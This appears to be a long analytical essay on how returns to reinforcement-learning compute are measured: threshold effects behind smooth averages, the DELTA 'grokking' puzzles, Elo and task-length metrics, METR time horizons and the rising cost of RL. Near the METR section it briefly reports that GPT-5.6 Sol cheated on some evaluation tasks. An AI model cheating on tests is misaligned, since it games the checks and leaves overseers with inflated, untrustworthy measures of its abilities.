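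The wrong moves in the chess experiments suggest how a run can end up below either limit. Once a model fails every attempt at a problem, training on that problem no longer moves it back towards the right answer. Cheng, Xie and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics. Some problems that the base model had solved 30% to 60% of the time ended training with a success rate near zero, apparently because learning other problems had interfered. Progress was more even with 128 attempts per problem instead of 8, using the same total compute. A better recipe can therefore raise the ceiling just by preserving abilities that the base model already has.

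## Why averages rise smoothly while single skills can appear suddenly

Every curve described so far plots an average over many problems, and an average can rise steadily even if no single problem does. Suppose each problem in a benchmark has its own compute threshold. A model with less RL compute than the threshold always fails the problem, and a model with more always solves it. The score at compute C is then the share of thresholds that training has passed:

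R(C) = 100 × (number of problems with a threshold of C or less) / n

Here n is the number of problems. The shape of the curve depends only on where the thresholds lie.

### Ten problems in two arrangements

This example uses a benchmark of ten problems. In the spread arrangement, the thresholds are 2, 6, 20, 60, 200, 600, 2,000, 6,000, 20,000 and 60,000 units of compute, each about three times the one before. In the bunched arrangement, they run from 1,100 to 2,000 in steps of 100. The table shows how many problems the model solves (own calculation).

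| Compute | Solved, spread thresholds | Solved, bunched thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

When the problems' thresholds are spread out, the score rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute. When the thresholds are bunched together, the score stays at zero through three tenfold increases, then goes from 0% to 100% as compute doubles. Each problem goes from unsolved to solved equally abruptly in both cases.

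If the thresholds are spread evenly over w tenfold steps, the slope is 100/w points per step. Ord's estimate of 16.5 points per step for o1 would correspond to a spread of about six steps (own calculation). If R0 is zero, the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted is the curve produced by thresholds with a bell-shaped distribution on the logarithmic axis, and B measures how tightly they cluster. Problems that no amount of compute would make solvable keep the ceiling below 100%.

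A bunch is easy to miss inside a larger benchmark. If we add the ten bunched problems to 90 others whose thresholds are spread evenly over the same five tenfold steps, the score rises by 18 points in four of the steps and by 28 in the one that contains the bunch (own calculation).

A smooth average is compatible with sudden changes in single skills, but it isn't evidence for them. Ten problems that all improved gradually together, from 0% to 100% over five tenfold increases in compute, would produce the same straight line as ten problems that were each solved suddenly at spread-out thresholds. An average can also hide losses like those Cheng, Huang and colleagues found, where RL suppresses strategies that some problems need. Only results for separate problems or skills can show whether each one improved suddenly, improved gradually or got worse.

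### The quantization account

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this kind of averaging to explain why a model's error in predicting text falls so regularly during pretraining. They proposed that a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that it either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. If the network learns them in order of usefulness, and the k-th one helps with a share of the data

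p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

then adding up the quanta still missing after the first n gives

L − L∞ ∝ n^−α

L is the average error and L∞ is what remains after the network has learned everything. Suppose also that the number of training steps needed for a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. The number learned after S steps then grows as S^(1/(α+1)), so

L − L∞ ∝ S^(−α/(α+1))

This is a power law. With α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in steps removes about 48% of the error that training can still remove (own calculation). A straight line needs a different distribution, in which each tenfold increase makes an equal share of the benchmark solvable. The quantization account shows how averaging can produce a regular curve, but it doesn't by itself explain log-linear returns to RL.

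Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular positions in a 100-digit binary string held an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law above. The error on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average error fell smoothly.

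In a family of language models tested on real text, predictions of some tokens improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved gradually across several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on many quanta. That may be right, but the hypothesis is hard to refute with such data because it fits both abrupt and gradual improvement.

The largest test since then comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They carried out more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. For each token in a validation set, they fitted an S-curve to the error and recorded its midpoint as the token's learning time. The rate at which the average error falls at point a in training is then approximately

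−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

where p is the distribution of learning times τ and g is the typical shape of one token's drop. Because the drops looked much alike, the distribution of learning times determined most of the shape of the average. The same token also tended to improve at the same stage in runs with different random seeds, so the timing wasn't just noise.

Wang and colleagues then gave more weight to training text whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen interval, and the average error fell 11% faster. This is stronger evidence than the fit alone because it shows that the learning times can be used to change the curve. But a single S-curve captures a token's largest drop in error even if the token improved in several stages, so the method could make learning look more sudden than it is.

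Other studies also find that averages hide sudden changes, but they differ on what determines the order of those changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose errors changed together and found frequent breakthroughs that the overall error curve obscured. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast error falls with training steps. Its alternative "domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, better matches the published exponents for training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews studies in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

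A model's score can jump even when the model itself changes gradually. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built internal features useful for a task before abruptly mastering it.

### A skill the base model never showed

Thresholds could be sharper in RL than in pretraining, because a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal on a problem until an attempt succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems for studying what happens when a base model seems unable to solve a problem at all.

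Their main experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for the factories, so that no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing.

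The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had a pass@128 of zero. If that means 128 failures on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000 (own calculation). This doesn't rule out very rare successes.

Ordinary RL made no progress, so Sun and colleagues rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model's score on this measure improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the model did learn, but its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising abruptly to nearly 100%.

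Each step used 768 attempts, so a success rate below 1% means fewer than 8 succeeded. The 450 steps took roughly 500 hours of GPU time (my calculation from the reported cost of a run). A developer who looked only at the success rate would have had little reason to continue.

The programs help explain the sudden rise. The base model wrote one that rejected a tape as soon as a colour broke the sequence. A program from the trained model kept track of how much of the sequence it had matched and continued searching after a mismatch. That method solves every puzzle in the family, so all 742 puzzles depended on the same missing skill and had almost the same threshold, like the bunched problems in the table.

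Sun and colleagues tried several ways to shorten the wait:

- Reusing up to three recent successful attempts when the same puzzle came up again brought the rise forward, but the model then took longer to reach its final level.
- Showing the model which tests its program had failed and letting it continue also helped, but made training less stable.
- Training on other puzzle families first worked only if they were closely related. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for HAS, while puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing binary numbers did not.

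These aids had limits. On a harder family of puzzles, which required adding colours to the front of a tape, partial credit rose a little, but the model never wrote a program that passed every test. In a run on the pattern-matching family, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call the abrupt rise "grokking". The term originally referred more narrowly to a network that memorises its training examples early and only much later does well on new ones. The model in this experiment, by contrast, failed even on its training puzzles until the rise.

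A 14-billion-parameter model from another developer showed the same pattern on HAS. So did the 4-billion-parameter model on problems that required writing a program to simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. It trained on 6,000 of these problems from six families, which included rotating containers, gravity and several balls at once. The success rate on the whole set stayed near zero for a long stretch, then jumped to about 70% around step 200.

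In this second result, the average itself jumped. The problem families look different, but they all require calculating collisions, and Sun and colleagues interpret the jump as the point at which the model could write stable code for that calculation. An average over several problem types can therefore rise suddenly if the same obstacle blocks most of them.

The new skill transferred only to some problems, though. The trained model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had seen only separately, but less than 10% of hard versions of the familiar problems. Its success rate stayed near zero on special cases in which the ball must repeat the same path forever.

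### Gaps in difficulty

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains such thresholds by treating the chance of completing a chain of reasoning as the product of the chances of getting each step right. For a chain of 50 steps, a success rate of 90% per step gives 0.5% overall, 95% gives 8% and 99% gives 61% (own calculation, assuming independent steps). Steady practice on problems the model can already solve may therefore let it solve others without learning any new kind of step.

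Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out what this implies for RL on problems of mixed difficulty. In their theoretical model, a small transformer already knows how to carry out each single step, but must learn which instruction to apply next. It earns a reward only if the final result is right. For a problem with L steps, the success rate and the training signal behave approximately as

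success ≈ Δ^L

signal ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the model favours the right next step over an unrelated one. The signal is weak when Δ is near 0 or 1. At Δ = 0.8, the signal from a 15-step problem is about 9 times weaker than from a 5-step problem, and the signal from a 35-step problem is about 800 times weaker than from a 5-step problem (own calculation, using the same Δ for every length).

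The model therefore has to learn from short problems first. If the next problems are only moderately longer, they begin to give a useful signal before the model has finished learning the short ones. If they are much longer, the model learns nearly all it can from the short problems before it can solve the long ones, and training goes through a long plateau.

Huang and colleagues proved that in either case, success at a given length rises quickly from 1% to 99% once it starts to improve. The gap changes how long it takes for that improvement to start. A smooth average in this model thus consists of many sudden gains in close succession.

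Their small-scale experiments showed the same contrast. When they trained on problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps together, progress at each length carried over to the next, but when they used 5 and 35 steps, success on the longer problems stayed near zero for the entire run.

They also trained two open language models to multiply whole numbers. The smaller model scored zero throughout 1,000 updates when it trained only on five-digit numbers, but passed 90% within 100 updates when it trained on three- or four-digit numbers. In mixtures with small gaps between number lengths, each length began to improve soon after the next easier one. With large gaps, the next length took much longer to start improving, and the hardest stayed at zero.

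The multiplication results only partly test the effect of gaps. For the larger model, one mixture had numbers of 4, 6 and 10 digits and the other had 4, 10 and 18, so failure at 18 digits could reflect how hard those problems are. The 10-digit problems are a fairer comparison because they appear in both mixtures. The theory is also narrow, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because difficulty varies only in the number of steps. Real problems can also be hard because they require rare knowledge, planning or search.

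Experimental results differ on how best to help a model learn a task it initially never solves. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Partial credit, incentives for varied attempts and finer assignment of credit to individual steps all failed, but adding easier examples worked without any change to the algorithm. In DELTA, by contrast, partial credit made one family of puzzles learnable, and poorly chosen easier puzzles didn't help. The results are compatible if partial credit and easier problems help only when they exercise the missing skill, which neither does automatically.

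These findings may also help explain why laboratories' curves look smooth. A developer who trains on a broad range of problems, and adds harder ones as the model improves, fills the gaps in difficulty that would otherwise cause plateaus. The smoothness would then come partly from the choice of training data, and a laboratory could not rely on it in a new field with few problems of intermediate difficulty.

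### A sudden change in reasoning length

Muse Spark went through a different kind of sudden change during RL, in the length of its reasoning. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized thinking time, and it calls the result a "phase transition". The model's reasoning first lengthened, then shortened as it learned to solve problems in some evaluations, including the AIME, with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened again. Its performance improved during both periods of lengthening.

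A simple calculation shows how a constant penalty can push in both directions. Suppose the score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in reasoning tokens t, and the penalty is λ points per token. The length that gives the highest reward is

t = b / (2.303 × λ)

With a penalty of one point per 1,000 tokens, the best length is about 13,000 tokens if b is 30 and 4,300 if b is 10 (own calculation). Training should therefore shorten the reasoning once extra thinking adds little, and lengthen it if extra thinking becomes more useful again. This explains the direction of the changes but not their speed. Meta's announcement doesn't give token counts or the number of steps the shortening took.

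The episode shows that the way a model works can change sharply during a training run whose scores Meta describes as log-linear. Meta reports a sudden fall in reasoning length, not a sudden rise in accuracy, so the episode isn't evidence of a jump in capability, either with compute or over calendar time. The published curves cover the training data and a separate set of unseen tasks, so they don't show whether accuracy on the AIME stayed smooth through the change.

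### From narrow jumps to broad ones

A model can make frequent sudden gains on narrow skills without ever making a broad jump. Suppose a benchmark weights 100 skills equally, each skill appears all at once, and the average score rises 16.5 points with each tenfold increase in compute. If the skills appear at even intervals on a logarithmic scale of compute, the model acquires a new one each time compute rises by about 15% (own calculation). Someone tracking that skill sees a dramatic change, but the average rises by only one point.

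For the average to jump, many thresholds have to lie close together. Unrelated skills are unlikely to line up this way by coincidence, so a shared obstacle is a more plausible cause, as in the bouncing-ball problems. How broad a jump could be therefore depends on how many tasks require the same missing ability, which is difficult to know before a model acquires it.

Benchmarks may be a poor guide to how suddenly single skills appear. Test designers often include problems from easy to very hard to distinguish between models, which spreads out the thresholds. The tasks that people want done aren't selected this way. If the spread column in the table above is a benchmark and the bunched column is a set of jobs that all require the same skill, then between 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute the model solves the usual two additional benchmark problems but goes from doing none of the jobs to doing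 all of them. Sun and colleagues make a related criticism of mixed benchmarks, in which easier problems obscure results on the few that a base model can't solve. They recommend tracking those few separately.

The broadest evidence on actual work suggests that tasks do not become solvable in large bunches. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. The success rate fell by only about 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in the time a person would need. If models mastered tasks in order of length, the rate would fall steeply at some duration, and that drop would move towards longer tasks as models improved. Newer models instead did better on short and long tasks alike. On tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the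 success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

That is good evidence against a sudden wave of automation across tasks of a particular length during this period. It is weaker evidence against other groups of tasks becoming automatable together. Tasks of equal length can depend on very different skills, and the success rate for each length is again an average, which can rise gradually even if models suddenly start succeeding at individual tasks. Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. This excluded much of the work that models could not yet help with, which is most likely to include groups of tasks that all require the same missing skill.

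## How the choice of measure changes the shape of the curve

Percentage scores have to flatten as they approach 100%. Elo ratings, which rank players by whom they beat, have no upper limit, and neither does the length of task a model can complete. The same progress can therefore look like a plateau on one chart and steady or even very rapid growth on another.

The Elo system comes from chess. It turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

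P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1, or 99%. The second 400 points multiply the odds by ten again but add only 8 percentage points to the chance of winning.

If a player's rating rises by b points with each tenfold step in compute, its chance of beating a fixed opponent is

P = 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^(b/400))

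where Cmid is the compute at which the two are equally strong. This is the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted, with R0 at zero, a ceiling of 100% and B equal to b/400 (own derivation). A straight Elo line and an S-shaped win rate can thus describe the same player. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give chess programs as an example. The programs may keep improving for a long time, but a cheap phone can already beat a world champion, so win rates against people no longer reveal the improvement.

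### Board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had saved versions of the networks play one another, with 1,024 games for each pair.

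Between random and perfect play, the best Elo rating achievable with a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of games (own calculation), which Jones rounds to two thirds. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, by Neumann and Gros (2022), found the same kind of straight line in Connect Four and Pentago. They note that the line implies a power law in playing strength, because Elo is a logarithmic scale.

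Performance rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether it would spike when a network hit on some key insight. Results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones. Jones cautions that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. The ratings stopped rising once the networks played perfectly, so a measure with no upper limit can still level off if the task limits how well anyone can play.

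Training and test-time compute could also substitute for each other. With ten times as much training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth as much search during a game to play equally well.

### Why average reward rises unevenly

For the many RL tasks that have no opponent, researchers usually report the average reward per game. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) explains why this can produce an irregular curve. In the shooting game StarPilot, the player earns 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The curve can therefore steepen because of how the game awards points, without any sudden change in learning.

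Their solution was to measure an agent by the least compute that would train any model in the same family to the same average reward. If it takes at least 10^16 FLOP to reach an average of 15, every agent that averages 15 has an "intrinsic performance" of 10^16 FLOP. The best agents then lie on a straight line by definition, which says nothing about how regular progress is. The useful finding was that the intrinsic performance I of the other agents followed a power law in model size N and the amount of play E:

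I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^(αN) + (Ec/E)^(αE)

The remaining symbols are fitted constants. A developer can use this law to choose the best model size for a budget, but not to forecast a reward that no agent has reached, because nobody yet knows how much compute it takes to reach it.

For two games, Hilton and colleagues found measures that were regular without this device. In CoinRun, an agent either collects a coin or fails. The ratio of failures to successes fell by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold step in the easy version and 3 in the hard one (converted from their exponents). These factors correspond to sigmoids with a B of 0.40 and 0.48, not far above the 0.30 to 0.33 that OpenAI's charts imply if scores run from zero to 100%. In the battle game Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo worked well except at the highest levels, where they suspect a ceiling.

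### Starpilot and Craftax

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Elo for two single-player games and tested how far the resulting line extrapolates. The games were Starpilot and Craftax, the latter a game of fighting and exploration. They trained small networks from scratch, not language models, with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates future reward.

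Zheng and colleagues produced ratings without opponents by running every agent on the same 1,024 game set-ups. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher reward on a set-up counted as the winner, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They calculated Elo ratings from these results and set the rating of a randomly acting agent to zero.

They also trained separate agents for each compute budget instead of plotting checkpoints from one run. They used small experiments to work out how batch size and learning rate should change with compute, then trained several model sizes ten times each at every budget and estimated the best rating achievable at that budget. They fitted a straight line to the results for budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP and tested it at ten and a hundred times the largest fitted budget.

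| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold step | 241 | 224 |
| Predicted at ten times the compute | 1,151.5 | 2,043.0 |
| Achieved | 1,110.7 | 2,087.5 |
| Error | +40.8 | −44.5 |
| Predicted at a hundred times the compute | 1,392.5 | 2,266.8 |
| Achieved | 1,312.3 | 2,185.9 |
| Error | +80.2 | +80.9 |

In win rates, the prediction errors were +5.8 and −6.4 percentage points at ten times the compute, and +11.3 and +11.4 at a hundred times. At a hundred times the compute, an agent with the predicted rating would therefore have beaten the real one in about 61% of games instead of 50%.

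Average reward was much harder to forecast than Elo. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the rewards well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit the data used to draw it. Zheng and colleagues compared the Elo forecasts only with straight-line forecasts of average reward, so a curve with a bend might have forecast reward more accurately.

These forecasts extend much further than those for language models, none of which covered a full tenfold increase in compute. But both forecasts at a hundred times the compute were too high by about a third of the gain from a tenfold increase. At that budget, Zheng and colleagues trained only the model size their rules recommended. Over the last tenfold increase, the recommended size gained 210 points in Starpilot, close to the slope of 241, but only 123 in Craftax, little more than half the slope (own calculation). The Elo line may have started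 to bend there, or the recommended settings may have worked less well at the larger scale.

The Craftax run still set a record, at 54.0% against a previous best of 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of experience, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

### A smaller model overtakes a larger one

Progress in Craftax was less orderly below the fitted range. A larger model did better than a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15.

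Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to the game's rules. On most levels, a player must defeat eight enemies to open the way to the next. On the first level, the way down to the dungeon is already open but hard to reach, because it lies inside a mountain. Agents of both sizes first learned to fight. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP, they had learned to enter the dungeon and had stopped fighting on the way, although fighting still earned rewards.

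An agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a bigger network to hold both. The smaller model could therefore make better use of the same compute, because it takes less compute to run and so gets more practice. Zheng and colleagues present this as a conjecture, but their records of each skill support it, since success at defeating enemies fell as success at entering the dungeon rose. They connect this trade-off to "Ray interference", in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

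The Elo line for Craftax starts at 10^15 FLOP, after the reversal, so the straight line is not evidence that progress was smooth before that point. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law holds in every RL environment, and they tested only one algorithm.

### What an Elo line leaves out

Elo records who won and ignores the margin. Suppose one system makes n independent attempts at a task, another makes m attempts of the same quality, and each keeps its best. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first system wins with probability n/(n + m). Its odds are n/m, which means its rating is higher by

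400 × log10(n/m)

Jones noticed that the Hex results resembled a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that ten times as many attempts add exactly 400 Elo points on any task with continuous scores. The gain is the same whether the best answer improves a lot or a little, so a straight Elo line can come from chance alone.

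Liu and colleagues compared the returns to test-time compute with the 400-point slope. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The Elo scale has no upper limit, but the curves still bent. By the largest budgets, all four agents were gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase in the combined results, so new attempts would have added more than continuing the old ones. On a shape-packing problem, three sessions of about 33 million tokens each beat one long session by 264 points.

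Ratings also depend on the set of players. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no direct meaning in terms of the task. A developer who needs to know how often an agent finishes a level or how much money it loses still has to measure that separately.

### Reliability per step

Task length has a more direct practical meaning. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes an n-step task with probability p^n. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises success on a 100-step task from about 37% to 90%.

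The longest task that the model completes with probability q follows from the same formula:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q)/ε

Here ε is the chance of an error at each step. Cutting errors to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. If ε falls as a power of compute, C^(−s), then the feasible length H grows as C^s. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, this is a straight line:

log10(H) = c + s × log10(C), and so H = 10^c × C^s

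The next table follows one imaginary model along such a line, with s = 0.5 (own calculation).

| Relative compute | Right per step | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 36.6% | 69 steps |
| 10 | 99.68% | 72.9% | 219 steps |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 693 steps |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 96.9% | 2,190 steps |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 6,930 steps |

The length of task the model can complete triples with each increase in compute, but a developer who charts success on 100-step tasks would see gains of 36, 18, 6 and 2 points and might conclude that progress was ending. Doubling the task length still takes four times the compute when s is 0.5.

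The true exponent could be much lower. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate through pretraining takes about 90 times the compute. At that rate, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would take about 3 million times the compute (own calculation). The estimate doesn't measure how quickly RL reduces errors.

The measure that matters depends on how the model is used. Fogelson and colleagues compare an engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours with one who wants to delegate the longest possible task. The engineer who checks often gains little once the agent is nearly always right between checks, while the one who delegates benefits from every further cut in errors. The same distinction applies to competition between developers. A developer whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit, but falls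 further behind on a measure that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute.

Real tasks aren't chains of equally hard, independent steps. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small risk of failure, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on most of these tasks. Agents evidently fail because of missing skills as well as slips, and they can also notice and repair some of their mistakes.

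### The dispute over emergent abilities

Compounding was central to an earlier dispute about pretraining. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small language models lacked it and larger ones had it, and they collected tasks on which scores stayed low and then rose sharply. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these sharp rises came from the measure. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a nearly right one. If a model has a chance p of getting each token right, its score on an answer of T tokens is roughly p^T, which can stay near zero while p improves steadily.

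This explains a late rise better than a steep one. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, a 22-fold drop in the error rate raises the score from 10% to 90%, however long the answer is. With s = 0.5, that takes about 2.7 tenfold increases in compute (own calculation). A longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper, though the rise could look abrupt on a chart with only a few widely spaced models.

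Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to check a smoother measure before concluding that a rise in scores reflects a jump in underlying ability. But a user who needs the whole answer to be right still experiences the change, and the argument doesn't apply to skills with a real threshold, such as those in Sun and colleagues' puzzles.

### Task length by release date

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of task length. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate at different task lengths and reports the length at which predicted success is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, regardless of how long the model works.

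METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. METR (2026) put the earlier trend at a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a factor of 3.3 per year (own calculations).

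These figures track release dates, not RL compute. Newer models also have more pretraining, different tools and larger test-time budgets, so the trend can't show how much another tenfold increase in RL compute would help. The same chart, with task length growing tenfold per year, could result from different relationships between task length and compute. If task length grew with the square root of compute, that trend would require a hundredfold increase in compute each year, or equivalent improvements in method, whereas a tenfold increase would be enough if it grew in proportion to compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis that found a power law between task length and training compute, but it inferred some of the task lengths from benchmark scores.

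The measurements are also becoming less certain, as METR acknowledges in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of those 228 tasks were that long. It also gives three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 if it counts as success.

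The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

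Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in task length could reflect models moving through this easier range.

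Some of METR's new tasks require judgement, such as designing evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark trend is therefore a poor guide to how long a task a company can safely delegate, though it may still hold for benchmark tasks, which are less messy than the companies' work.

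## What each further tenfold step costs

A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total cost of training a model by only about 9% when RL is 1% of that cost, but almost tenfold when RL is most of it. In late 2025, Ord argued that laboratories had nearly run out of cheap increases in RL compute. If so, most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

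### Ord's exchange rate

The argument starts from the two o1 charts, in which the RL line is about half as steep as the test-time line. If two kinds of compute produce the same gain, then

b_RL × log10(m_RL) = b_test × log10(m_test), and so m_RL = m_test^(b_test/b_RL)

Here b is the slope and m is the multiple of compute, for RL and test-time compute respectively. If the RL slope is half the test-time slope, the exponent is 2, so a gain that takes about 3 times the test-time compute takes 10 times the RL compute, and a gain that takes 100 times the test-time compute takes 10,000 times the RL compute.

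Ord thinks that going from 20% to 80% on a reasoning benchmark usually takes a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. He found about the same slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. He acknowledges that scores level off sooner or rise more slowly for other combinations of model and benchmark.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation of OpenAI's models used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He cites two estimates, one by Jones and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much test-time compute. Squaring 1,000 gives a million, his rough figure for the increase in RL compute that would match one GPT generation.

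Ord attributes RL's large gains so far entirely to how little compute it started with. He estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by late 2025, while total training cost had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would raise the total cost about a millionfold too. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. To use a million times as much compute, it would have to replace each GPU with five data centres as large as the existing one and use five years of the world's electricity.

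### The budget arithmetic

Let r be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. If pretraining stays the same, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

The table applies this formula, and its equivalent for a hundredfold increase, to several starting points (own calculation; the 5.5 is also Ord's figure).

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute after 10 times the RL | After 100 times the RL |
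|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 17.5 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

A laboratory that starts at 1% can take two tenfold steps and only double its total. The third step multiplies the total by 5.5.

The change comes sooner in dollars, because RL uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI converts operations into costs by assuming that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL. If RL and pretraining used equal compute, RL would therefore already account for two thirds of the total cost, and the next tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply that total by 7 (own calculation).

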